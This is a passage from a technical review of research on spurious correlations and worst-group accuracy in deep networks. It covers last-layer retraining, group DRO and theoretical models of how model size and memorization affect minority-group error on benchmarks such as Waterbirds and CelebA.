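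These results are compatible with those of 2020, when larger models did worse because they lost the benefit of reweighting, which standard training doesn't use. But Pham and colleagues do show that the general claim that bigger models hurt minorities, which their workshop abstract describes as a popular belief, is false unless it specifies the training objective.

The ResNet depth series compares large networks with larger ones, since even ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, against 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. It would therefore miss any harm that begins when a model first becomes able to fit its training data. The series that start with very small models are the ones repeated from 2020, and they also showed no harm under standard training.

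The gains cannot be attributed to size alone, because a pretrained ResNet152 also differs from a pretrained ResNet18 in what it learned from its earlier data. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size, so better pretrained features probably account for much of the gain. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues reran the comparison with balanced classes and found that the benefit of scale depends on the balancing.

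A larger network may do no worse than a smaller one and still misclassify most waterbirds on land. In their own standard training runs, Pham and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 39.5 percent on Waterbirds, 58.4 percent on CelebA and 67.5 percent on MultiNLI. The 2019 group DRO figures they list for comparison are 10 to 45 points higher.

### Learning a feature and using it

Such a failure can have two causes. The early layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features (2,048 of them in ResNet50), and the last layer is a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of them. The early layers may not have learned to detect the bird, or they may detect it well while the last layer gives too much weight to the background. Test error is the same in both cases, but the second is much easier to repair.

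Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) found in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* that in certain settings the bias lies in the last layer. When they plotted a network's features after standard training, examples from the same group clustered together reasonably well. But the network's logits, the scores it uses to pick a label, were shifted by a consistent amount between groups.

Menon and colleagues tested two corrections that leave the early layers alone. One is to freeze the features and retrain only the classifier, for example on data from which they had removed part of the dominant groups. The other keeps the whole network and moves the decision threshold. If *f*(*x*) is the logit, the usual rule predicts the positive class when *f*(*x*) > 0, and the corrected rule predicts it when

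$$f(x) > t_{a(x)}$$

where the threshold *t* depends on the spurious attribute *a*(*x*) and comes from a validation set. Both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training itself. After correction, larger models could have lower worst-group error than smaller ones.

A later measurement in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) helps explain why such a crude correction can work. The paper tested a network on the birds alone, the backgrounds alone and the complete Waterbirds images. The logit for a complete image was close to the sum of the logits for its two parts. A water background therefore shifts the logit towards "waterbird" by a similar amount in every image, and a separate threshold for images with water backgrounds can cancel that shift.

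The synthetic data of 2020 illustrates the possible gain. The best classifier for the unweighted data gets 54 percent of minority examples wrong because the attribute shifts its output by a fixed amount. Cancelling that shift lowers the error to 16 percent, the lowest possible with the core feature, which was already available to the classifier.

The threshold correction requires the attribute of every new example, while retraining the last layer requires group labels only for the retraining data.

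### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned that option into a standard method, deep feature reweighting. They train a network in the standard way, discard its last layer, and fit a logistic regression to the features of a small held-out set, drawn from the validation data, in which all groups are equally large. The regression has an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. To use more of the data, they fit it on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

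The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The CivilComments figures are for the version that keeps identities separate.

| Dataset | Standard training | After retraining the last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Average accuracy fell by four or five points on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it fell by less than one. Group DRO needs group labels for the entire training set, while retraining the last layer on Waterbirds needs them for about 500 validation images. These images are enough only because the network has already learned the features. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all the layers from scratch on the same balanced images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6 percent.

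They also looked for the core feature more directly, by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background and testing them on birds against plain grey. A network trained at the usual 95 percent correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent on ordinary test images and 93.7 percent on grey ones. With no minority examples in training, the figures were 38.4 and 94.0 percent. A network trained only on grey images reached 95.5 percent on them. So networks that did badly on unusual backgrounds could still recognize the birds on grey nearly as well as a network trained without backgrounds.

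### Did the network learn the core feature or inherit it?

All these Waterbirds networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore compared three feature extractors, giving the worst-group accuracy before and after they retrained the last layer:

| Feature extractor | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
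|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on the dataset | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on the dataset from scratch | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| Pretrained only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features come from pretraining, and a network trained from scratch on fewer than 5,000 images learns little about birds. CelebA is more informative because a network with no pretraining learned features that could detect blond hair on men with 85 percent accuracy, though its own last layer was only 40 percent accurate.

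The same table may be a reason to be cautious about one flat line in Pham and colleagues' results. If their Waterbirds networks trained from scratch had worst-group accuracy anywhere near 7 percent, larger ones could not have done much worse.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed the simple spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When each top digit always appeared with the same bottom class in training, the network relied on the top half alone and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Even then, a new last layer could often recover the core feature from the network's learned representations.

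Recovering a feature this way doesn't prove that the network learned it, because features for reading one digit may help with another. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on only the top halves of images, then retrained its last layer on complete images. The control's worst-group accuracy was 92.5 percent for digits, 92.1 for clothing and 61.4 for vehicles. At perfect correlation, the original network clearly beat the control only on digits, where it reached about 99 percent. For clothing and vehicles, it had apparently learned nothing useful about the core feature.

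But when 1 percent of the training images broke the correlation, the network beat the control on all three tasks. If it had fitted these exceptions only through details specific to each image, its features should have been no better than the control's.

### Better features, the same last layer

If the early layers learn the core feature under standard training, methods such as group DRO may succeed because of how they train the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks with several methods and then giving each a new last layer fitted to balanced held-out data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 percent with standard training and 90.6 percent with group DRO. With the new last layers, it was 91.1 percent for standard training and 90.0 percent for group DRO. Across six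 datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no group robustness method beat standard training by more than one or two points after the last layer was retrained.

With reweighting, one of these methods, worst-group accuracy deteriorated during training on several datasets, as the work on interpolation predicts, but the accuracy after retraining hardly changed. Late in training, the last layer gives more weight to the spurious feature while the core feature remains in the network. Regularization shows a similar pattern. On CelebA, the network without weight decay (an L2 penalty) had the lowest worst-group accuracy of those compared, about five points below the best, but the highest after retraining. So the L2 penalties and early stopping that mattered so much in 2019 probably worked mainly by changing how the last layer used its features.

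In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, so the harm from increasing model size had to arise in the last layer. Their CelebA networks learned their own features, and nobody in these studies retrained the last layers of those networks to see where the harm arose.

Izmailov and colleagues also compared networks with many architectures, sizes and kinds of pretraining, testing 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA. Before retraining, average accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy poorly. Many Waterbirds networks had a worst-group accuracy near 20 percent whatever their average. On CelebA, the best worst-group accuracy was 51 percent, from a ResNet101 with an average accuracy of 95.45 percent. ConvNext XLarge, a much larger network, had a higher average accuracy, 96.2 percent, but a lower worst-group accuracy.

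After retraining, the relation became close to linear, and the networks with the best average accuracy also had the best worst-group accuracy. ConvNext Large reached 97.2 percent on Waterbirds and 92.2 percent on CelebA. This fits Menon and colleagues' finding that larger models can do better on rare groups once the classifier is corrected. Pham and colleagues may have seen no gain from size on CelebA because the larger networks had better features that their last layers did not use.

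The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because pretraining data and architecture also changed. The Waterbirds result provides little evidence about training. A ConvNext Large pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species, reached 94.0 percent before training on any Waterbirds images and 94.3 percent afterwards. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of feature learning.

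### Why a new last layer helps

Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on examples that the network has not seen, in groups of equal size. Either the new examples or the equal group sizes could explain the improvement.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reported in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that retraining the last layer on a held-out set brought large gains, even when only a small proportion of that set was worst-group data. They called this a "free lunch", since one could hold back part of the training data and get a better model without any group labels. If that is right, retraining on examples the model has not seen helps in itself.

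Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, began with an explanation of this kind. In long training, the features of all examples in a class can shrink towards the class mean, a process known as neural collapse. Majority examples dominate that mean, so a classifier fitted to collapsed features would be biased. Features of unseen examples do not collapse, so retraining the last layer on them might produce a max-margin classifier that treats the groups more evenly.

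Their experiments ruled this out. A measure of collapse was similar on training and held-out data. It dropped in the first few passes and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new last layer had not reached the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps, as expected from the slow logarithmic rate in the theory. The smallest margin in a group weakly predicted accuracy on that group, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.53 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments.

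Hill and colleagues then varied the group balance in both stages, with minority groups from 5 to 100 percent of the size of the majority groups, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they added the held-out examples to the training data of the network that was not retrained. Retraining helped significantly only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. A last layer retrained at a given balance had about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that balance. The two accuracies were strongly correlated on Waterbirds and CivilComments (above 0.9 on average), but less consistently on CelebA.

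Retraining without any balancing gave no improvement over standard training on any of the four unmodified benchmarks. Hill and colleagues trace the earlier gains to two sources. On CelebA and CivilComments, the 2023 baseline used a form of class balancing that lowers worst-group accuracy in long training, so retraining had an artificially weak model to improve on. On Waterbirds, the held-out data came from the validation set, where group sizes are more even than in the training set. They explain automatic feature reweighting in a similar way. It has no group labels but gives extra weight to held-out examples that the network predicts poorly, many of which belong to minority groups.

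So the gain comes from balanced data. Because the early layers are frozen, a new last layer can only reweight the features they already compute, and balanced data makes the new weights favor the core feature. But a few combinations of class balancing and retraining beat every network trained in one stage by at least one standard deviation, so balance may not be the whole explanation.

Weighting the held-out examples can also balance them, although such weights lose their effect on models that interpolate. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) explain in *Thumb on the Scale* that weighting still works for the last layer because it often has fewer parameters than there are held-out examples and cannot separate them. Reweighting then works as it does for any small model.

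They worked out the best weight for unequal classes with Gaussian features and a squared-error loss. Let π be the minority class's share of the data and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The two classes have equal error when the minority has the weight

$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

The first term is the usual correction, the ratio of the class sizes. The second grows with the number of features. With a minority share of 20 percent, the usual weight is 4, but the formula gives 7 at δ = 0.2 and 13 at δ = 0.3. The required weight becomes infinite when the number of features equals the number of examples in a class-balanced subsample, which here happens at δ = 0.4. Beyond that point, no weight equalizes the errors.

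As a classifier grows relative to its data, protecting the minority takes larger and larger weights, until eventually no weight is enough. This is a more gradual version of what happened to the reweighted models of 2020. However, the theory does not include a spurious feature, and in the experiments Stromberg and colleagues had to replace the number of features with an "effective" number, which was only three on CelebA.

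### Memorized as well as learned

Kirichenko and colleagues still found evidence that networks memorize minority examples. They retrained last layers on balanced subsets of the training data instead of validation data. In one version, the network had already trained on the minority examples in the subset. In the other, they removed the minority groups before training the network and used them only to retrain the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining.

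| Dataset | Network trained on the minority examples | Network trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 80.7 | 89.0 |
| MultiNLI | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| CivilComments | 58.0 | 66.5 |

On CelebA, features from a network trained without any blond men worked better for blond men than features from a network trained on 1,387 of them. Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation is that once a network has fitted a minority example, that example's features no longer resemble those of new examples from the same group, so a last layer trained on the fitted examples works less well on new ones. Plots of the Waterbirds features show such a shift. For this reason, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, retrain the classifier on a separate part of the data, aiming to use the features from standard training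 without their memorized part.

On these benchmarks, large networks therefore both memorize minority examples and learn the core feature, so the claim that they memorize *instead of* learning it is wrong. The exceptions are cases such as the car and truck images at perfect correlation, where the network could fit the training data using the spurious feature alone.

This evidence does not contradict the 2020 proof, which concerns how a classifier uses features. The proof's linear model receives the core feature as an input, and the theorem is about the weight that the classifier gives it. The proof therefore describes the last layer of a deep network and is a poor guide to what the early layers learn.

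The results of Hill and colleagues count against the idea that memorization causes the last layer to neglect the core feature, at least for standard training. They retrained the last layer on held-out data with the original imbalance, and the network had memorized none of these examples. On CivilComments, the new last layer had 768 inputs and about 22,600 examples, far too many for it to memorize one by one. It still did no better on the worst group than a network with standard training on all the data, including the held-out examples. The imbalance alone was enough to make the new layer rely on the spurious feature.

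## Theories from 2022 to 2025 that reach different conclusions about model size

Three theories from 2022 to 2025 study the effect of model size under standard training, with squared error in place of the logistic loss. They use mathematical models that, unlike real networks, can grow while their features stay fixed. The theories reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how the groups differ.

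### Groups with different labeling rules

Maity and colleagues study regression, where the label is a number. Inputs *x* have the same distribution in both groups, but the rule that links them to the label differs:

$$y = \beta_{\min}\cdot x + \varepsilon \ \text{ (minority)}, \qquad y = \beta_{\mathrm{maj}}\cdot x + \varepsilon \ \text{ (majority)}$$

The noise ε has variance σ², and a share p_maj of the *n* training examples comes from the majority. The model computes *N* random features of the input and learns one weight for each. Its overparameterization ratio is γ = *N*/*n*. When γ is above 1, many sets of weights fit every label exactly, and the analysis uses the set with the smallest norm.

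Minority error here is the mean squared difference between the prediction and $\beta_{\min}\cdot x$. It splits into bias, the error that remains after averaging predictions over the label noise, and variance, the part due to that noise. Let δ be the difference between the two rules, $\beta_{\mathrm{maj}} - \beta_{\min}$. As *n*, *N* and the input dimension grow in proportion, the minority error tends to

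$$\|\beta_{\min}\|^2 B + \|\delta\|^2\left[p_{\mathrm{maj}}(1-p_{\mathrm{maj}})V + p_{\mathrm{maj}}^2\Psi\right] + (\beta_{\min}\cdot\delta)\,p_{\mathrm{maj}}(B - 1 + \Psi) + \sigma^2 V$$

*B*, *V* and Ψ depend only on the nonlinearity and on the ratios between *n*, *N* and the dimension. The first and last terms would appear even with a single group, while the middle terms come from the disagreement between the groups. *V* multiplies part of that disagreement, just as it multiplies the label noise. Since the inputs contain no information about the group, a minority label looks like a majority label with a large error. The term with $p_{\mathrm{maj}}^2$ reflects the influence of the majority's rule.

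Maity and colleagues plotted these formulas for several imbalances and several angles between the two rules. As γ rose beyond 1, the variance fell and the bias fell or stayed level. They conclude that overparameterization improves minority error or does no harm. Their abstract says that overparameterization "always improves" minority error, but they inferred this from the curves and did not prove that the error must fall.

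The comparison also starts at γ = 1, where the error peaks under double descent. If the two rules are exact opposites of length 1 and p_maj is 0.8, a model that can express a linear rule and has plenty of data learns their weighted average, which is −0.6 times the minority's rule. Its minority error is 1.6², or 2.56, while a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1. For this minority, a model too small to learn anything has a lower error than every larger one, and increasing γ beyond 1 only lowers the error from its peak.

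This setup has no separate spurious feature and no core feature that gives the right label in both groups. Maity and colleagues call identical input distributions the worst case for the minority, because a large model then cannot tell the groups apart and fit each separately. This holds for groups with conflicting rules, but the failure described in 2020 is different because it depends on an input, such as the background, that differs between the groups.

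### The same data with a linear model or a classifier

Before turning to random features, Maity and colleagues analyzed plain linear regression and got the opposite result. When the signal was strong relative to the noise, minority error rose with overparameterization. The simplest case is the one where the two groups have the same rule. With γ now the number of input dimensions divided by *n*, the error for γ > 1 is

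$$\|\beta\|^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma - 1}$$

With σ² = 1 and a signal ten times as strong, this error is lowest, at about 5.3, when γ is near 1.5. It rises to 7.8 at γ = 4 and 9.1 at γ = 10, and approaches 10, the error of a model that always predicts zero, as γ increases further. A linear model has one weight per input dimension, so it can only grow if the inputs gain dimensions. The same total signal is then spread over more dimensions than *n* examples can determine.

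This harm also appears when the groups are identical, so it is not specific to minorities. In the analysis by Maity and colleagues, the terms that come from disagreement between the groups shrink as γ grows. Random features avoid the problem because *N* can increase while the inputs stay the same. Maity and colleagues say they changed models partly because the linear result did not match the experiments of Pham and colleagues. Their final theory's agreement with those experiments is therefore weaker support than an independent prediction would have been.

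They also simulated classification with a max-margin classifier on random features. The 400 training examples had 200 input dimensions, and 95 percent of the examples came from the majority. *N* ranged from 400 to 2,400. As the model grew, majority error always fell, while minority error fell when the angle between the two rules was acute and rose when it was obtuse.

This has to happen at 180 degrees, because the minority's labels are then the reverse of the majority's for the same inputs. The classifier's minority error is therefore one minus its majority error, and any gain for the majority is an equal loss for the minority. Maity and colleagues suggest that classification differs from regression partly because signal and noise are hard to tune separately in classification. How each task measures error probably matters too. Classification error depends only on the sign of the output, whereas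 squared error also depends on its size. Near γ = 1 a regression model can produce very large outputs, which raise squared error so much that the benefit of shrinking them outweighs the pull towards the wrong rule.

In the regression theory, subsampling lowered minority error when the two rules were far apart. When they were close, subsampling large models did slightly worse than standard training because it discarded majority examples that would have helped. Maity and colleagues warn practitioners not to treat a larger model as a substitute for subsampling or group DRO.

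### Features that vary only in the minority

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) lets the groups differ in their inputs, labeling rules and label noise. It uses ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty of strength λ. In the main version, the model first passes the *d* input features through *m* random projections, like a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. The number of parameters per example, *m*/*n*, can then vary separately from the number of features per example, *d*/*n*. The main theorem gives each group's error as bias plus variance, in terms of six quantities that solve a system of equations.

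For minority error, they made 90 percent of the examples majority and gave both groups the same true weights. The core features vary in both groups. The "extraneous" features vary only in the minority and are always zero in the majority. The theory, which simulations with 400 examples matched closely, makes several predictions:

- Minority error can peak at more than one model size. As features are added, the peaks move to larger models, until they occur at *m* = *n*.
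- Very large models have the highest minority error when the number of features is close to the number of examples.
- When fewer of the features are core features, more model sizes have a peak. For some values of *d*/*n* below 1, minority error also levels off above majority error, so no increase in size closes the gap.

A calculation with 400 examples, 40 of them from the minority, shows where such a gap comes from. It uses 150 core and 150 extraneous features, lets *m* grow without limit and shrinks the penalty to zero. The 360 majority examples determine the core weights, with a squared error of about 0.72. Only the 40 minority examples carry information about the 150 extraneous weights, so the model can use those features to fit all 40 labels exactly, including their noise. With the variances that Subramonian and colleagues used for their main figure, this raises the minority error to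 about 1.42, compared with about 0.82 if the model kept the same core weights and ignored the extraneous features.

So memorization does hurt the minority in this model, but in a different way from the 2020 account. Here the error comes directly from the noise that the model has fitted. In the 2020 account, fitting a minority example is harmless in itself, and the damage comes from relying on the spurious feature elsewhere. The extraneous features also help determine the minority's labels here, rather than being misleading, and the model does badly because it has too few examples to learn their weights. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix, although the main text presents the persistent gap as support for the 2020 finding. The support is weak because the gap only persists in larger models, whereas the 2020 finding was that larger models make the minority error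 worse.

Without the projections, the number of parameters equals the number of features, as in the linear model of Maity and colleagues. The effect of a larger model then can't be separated from the effect of a higher-dimensional problem, so Subramonian and colleagues use this version mainly as an introductory case.

### Regularization, early stopping and a ratio of gaps

A second set of results concerns what Subramonian and colleagues call bias amplification. They take the gap in error between the groups when one model is trained on both, and divide it by the gap when each group has its own model. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification, which can occur even when the groups are the same size and there is no spurious correlation.

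In this setting, with three features for every four examples, the ratio was close to 1 at every model size when the penalty was strong. As the penalty weakened, the ratio generally rose above 1 and leveled off for models with more parameters than examples, and fell below 1 for smaller models. For models with about one parameter per example, the ratio first fell and then rose, so an intermediate penalty could be best.

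The same curves describe early stopping if one treats training for a time *t* as a penalty of 1/*t*. This is a reasonable approximation for least squares, since earlier work showed that the stopped model's error is at most 1.69 times the penalized model's. Under this approximation, long training widens the gap in large models and narrows it in small ones.

The ratio is a poor measure of minority error by itself. In one special case that Subramonian and colleagues solve approximately, it equals *c*/|*c* − 1|, where *c* is the label noise variance of the second group divided by that of the first. The ratio is 2 at *c* = 2 and 11 at *c* = 1.1. It becomes infinite at *c* = 1 because separate models would have no gap there, while the gap in the joint model is proportional to *c*.

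The gap in the joint model is more informative about size. With equal groups and fewer features than examples, the gap generally shrinks and levels off as the model grows. With more features than examples, it rises to a peak at *m* = *n* and then falls. When the numbers of features and examples are nearly equal, it rises with size and stays high. Subramonian and colleagues checked the first case on a convolutional network that classified red and green handwritten digits. As they widened its last hidden layer, the gap between colors appeared to shrink and level off. However, color was independent of the label, so there was no spurious correlation, and training lasted only 80 steps, which left little opportunity to memorize.

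### A spurious feature that adds no information

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, by Bombari and Mondelli, analyzes inputs that each have a core part and a spurious part, such as a boat and the blue background around it. The label is a linear function of the core part plus noise. The spurious part is correlated with the core part but provides no further information about the label once the core part is known.

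To measure reliance on the spurious part, they keep the background, replace the boat with an unrelated object such as a truck, and ask whether the output still follows the original label:

$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\left(f(\tilde{x}_{\mathrm{core}},\, x_{\mathrm{spu}}),\ y\right)$$

where $\tilde{x}_{\mathrm{core}}$ is the replacement and *y* the label of the original image. A model that ignores the background has a covariance of zero. The measure is related to worst-group error but is not the same thing. If outputs and noiseless labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, a covariance of 0.28 guarantees a squared error of only about 0.08 on inputs whose core and spurious parts are independent.

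For linear regression with no penalty and more examples than inputs, the covariance is zero on average. With a penalty it becomes positive. The general formula involves the covariance matrix of all inputs, but it simplifies when each core input has variance 1 and is paired with one spurious input of variance *v*, with correlation ρ between them:

$$\mathcal{C} \approx \frac{\tau\rho^2 v}{(1+\tau)(v+\tau) - \rho^2 v}$$

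Here τ is an effective penalty that grows with λ. For ρ = 0.9 and *v* = 1, the covariance is 0.14 at τ = 0.05, peaks at 0.28 near τ = 0.44, and falls to 0.12 at τ = 5.

It rises at first because an L2 penalty is smaller when weight is divided between correlated inputs. If two inputs were identical, a weight of one-half on each would give the same output as a weight of 1 on the first, with half the squared norm. It falls again because a very strong penalty shrinks every output.

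The formula also shows that a feature can be easy because its values are large. Larger values need less weight for the same effect, so at τ = 0.44, raising *v* from 0.1 to 1 to 10 raises the covariance from 0.05 to 0.28 to 0.51. More generally, Bombari and Mondelli prove an upper bound on reliance that grows with the largest eigenvalue of the spurious part's covariance matrix, which is the variance along its dominant direction. A blue background is easy in this sense because its pixels vary together. They tested this on CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks by whitening the backgrounds, which spreads the variance more evenly over directions. The model relied less on the background as they whitened it more.

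Easier backgrounds increased reliance on the background but lowered loss on test images with the usual correlation, since most boats in those images are also surrounded by blue. Bombari and Mondelli prove a related trade-off for the penalty λ. If the core inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances and there are enough examples, the λ with the lowest test loss lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising with λ. Tuning the penalty for average error therefore selects a model that uses the background.

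The linear theory may help explain why a strong L2 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under standard training in the 2019 experiments. It is at most part of the explanation, because the Waterbirds network in those experiments also failed to fit much of its rarest training group.

### How width acts as a penalty

To study size, Bombari and Mondelli replace the linear model with *p* random features, where *p* is much larger than the number of examples. They prove that this model makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with an effective penalty of

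$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

The core and spurious parts have *d* inputs each. The constants $\mu_1^2$ and $\tilde{\mu}^2$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function, respectively. The effective penalty is positive even with λ = 0, so a very wide model relies on the spurious feature where an unpenalized linear model would not. In simulations with 400 core inputs and 2,000 examples, the tanh activation gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious feature, while a nearly linear activation gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance. A two-layer network trained on colored digits and on boats and trucks also kept relying on the spurious feature as its penalty approached zero.

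The proof connects this result to the 2020 theorem. In a wide random-features model, the similarity between two training examples is close to the similarity of their raw inputs, plus a constant only when an example is compared with itself. Each example therefore has its own component, nearly orthogonal to those of the other examples. Sagawa and colleagues had to add noise features to their linear model to get such components, but here an ordinary nonlinearity produces them. A model that fits every label uses these components to fit the linear part's residuals. This adds a squared norm proportional to the sum of squared residuals, so the smallest-norm solution makes the same tradeoff between weight size and residuals as ridge regression.

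Width appears only in the term λ/*p*. Widening an already very wide model has no effect without an explicit penalty, and with one it lowers the effective penalty towards a fixed floor. So the theory predicts that a very wide nonlinear model will differ from a plain linear one, but not that models will get steadily worse as they get wider. It also predicts that more data lowers the effective penalty.

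### Which disagreements are real

The table lists these theories alongside the 2020 theorem and Behnia and colleagues' linear model, which uses a loss adjusted for group sizes.

| Theory | How the groups differ | Loss | Measure of size | Spurious feature | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, Theorem 1 | spurious feature reversed in the minority; noisy core feature | reweighted logistic | number of noise features | yes | minority error rises from below 1/4 to at least 2/3 |
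| Maity and colleagues, regression | different labeling rules, same inputs | squared error | random features per example, above 1 | no | minority error falls or stays level |
| Maity and colleagues, classification (simulation) | different labeling rules, same inputs | max-margin | random features per example, from 1 to 6 | no | minority error falls if the rules are similar, rises if they conflict |
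| Subramonian and colleagues | minority has extra, useful features | squared error with L2 penalty | random projections per example | no | minority error peaks, then levels off, sometimes above majority error |
| Bombari and Mondelli | no separate groups; spurious part correlated with core part | squared error with L2 penalty | random features, far more than examples | yes | reliance appears even without a penalty, then stops depending on width |
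| Behnia and colleagues | spurious feature reversed in the minority | logistic with group-specific factors | input dimension | yes | worst-group error can vanish if the signal grows too; without the factors it need not |

The 2020 theorem and the regression result of Maity and colleagues are consistent, although they appear to conflict more sharply than the other results. The theorem compares a small reweighted model with a large one, while the regression result covers standard training and compares large models with larger ones.

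Adding reweighting to their model would reproduce the 2020 pattern. With the two opposite rules, a reweighted model that is small relative to its data learns their equal average, which is zero, and has a minority error of 1. Reweighting has no effect on a model that fits every label exactly, because it does so whatever the weights are. Such a model still leans towards the majority's rule, and its minority error is above 1. Larger models would then do worse under reweighting even though the data contain no spurious feature. This supports the explanation that larger models do worse because the weights stop having an effect, which does not require a preference for memorizing fewer examples.

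The predicted effect of size can reverse between regression and classification even when the groups differ in the same way. The classification result is closer to what the experiments measure, because worst-group error counts wrong labels, but it is based on a simulation and has not been proved as a theorem. The choice of loss can matter just as much among classifiers, as Behnia and colleagues show with their adjusted loss.

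The theories also disagree about small models under standard training. According to Bombari and Mondelli, a linear model with enough data and no penalty does not rely on the spurious feature, so the reliance arises from moving to a very wide model. In the 2020 synthetic data from Sagawa and colleagues, using the spurious feature improves a small model's predictions under standard training. The two setups place the noise differently. Sagawa and colleagues generate the core feature as a noisy copy of the label, so the spurious feature can help predict the label even when the core feature is known. In Bombari and Mondelli's regression model, the core feature determines the label except for added noise, which the spurious feature cannot predict.

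Experiments can help show which assumption is closer to practice. Small models under standard training on Waterbirds and CelebA had high worst-group error too, which suggests that the core feature is noisy in the relevant sense, at least as those models represented it. A small model can also favor the spurious feature because it learns that feature first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a network that cannot memorize because it trains on fresh examples at every step. As the input dimension grows and the minority's share shrinks to zero, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority.

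## Direct tests of whether memorization is the cause, 2024 to 2026

A network that cannot memorize may still rely on a spurious feature, so memorization can't be the only cause of minority error. The best way to test whether it is a cause at all is to change a model's ability to memorize without changing the spurious correlation.

### The same correlation with and without noise features

Bayat and colleagues did this in a linear model adapted from the 2020 one. The model has a core feature, a spurious feature γ times as large, and *d* noise features of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. In their illustration, γ is 5, the core feature predicts the label perfectly, and the spurious attribute agrees with the label in 90 percent of the training examples.

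They first trained the model with the noise features switched off. Gradient descent learned the spurious feature first, which is faster to learn because of its larger scale, and the model soon classified the majority examples correctly. The minority examples then accounted for most of the remaining loss. To fit them, the model had to shift weight to the core feature, and it then classified new minority examples correctly.

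With the noise features on, training began the same way, but the model then used the noise to fit the minority examples. The loss fell to zero, so training no longer pushed the model towards the core feature, and it failed on new minority examples. Both runs used standard training and the same spurious correlation, so in this setup the ability to memorize determines whether the model misclassifies new minority examples.

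Their Theorem 2.2 states this for a logistic regression with an L2 penalty λ. The number of training examples *n* grows without limit, λ shrinks to zero slowly enough that λ√*n* still grows, and the attribute agrees with the label in more than 50.1 percent of the training examples. The classifier then fits the training set perfectly, and its behavior on new examples depends on the noise:

- If $\sigma_\epsilon$ tends to zero, the probability that it predicts the true label tends to 1.
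- If $\sigma_\epsilon$ stays above some positive value, $d \gg \log n$ and $\gamma \gg \sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, where *m* is the number of majority examples, the probability that it predicts the label matching the spurious attribute tends to 1.

The condition on *d* is meant to keep the noise vectors nearly at right angles to each other. The condition on γ means that fitting the majority examples through the spurious feature takes a much smaller weight norm than memorizing them.

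Bayat and colleagues write the weights as a weighted sum of training examples and show that all examples in a group have nearly the same coefficient. The outcome then depends on whether the spurious feature contributes more to the output than the core feature does. For this step, they rely on the 2023 theorem by Puli and colleagues. That theorem also requires the number of noise features to grow with the number of minority examples, a requirement missing from the condition $d \gg \log n$.

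A rough calculation, which is not in either paper, suggests that the count matters. Suppose there are *k* minority examples, the noise vectors are at right angles with squared length $L = \sigma_\epsilon^2 d$, and the majority is too large to memorize. Every majority example needs a margin of 1. If the spurious feature supplies *s* of it and the core feature supplies 1 − *s*, each minority example falls short by 2*s*, and its noise has to make up the difference. The squared norm of the weights is

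$$(1-s)^2 + \frac{s^2}{\gamma^2} + \frac{4ks^2}{L}$$

New examples follow the spurious feature when the best *s* is above one-half, which happens when

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2} + \frac{4k}{L} < 1$$

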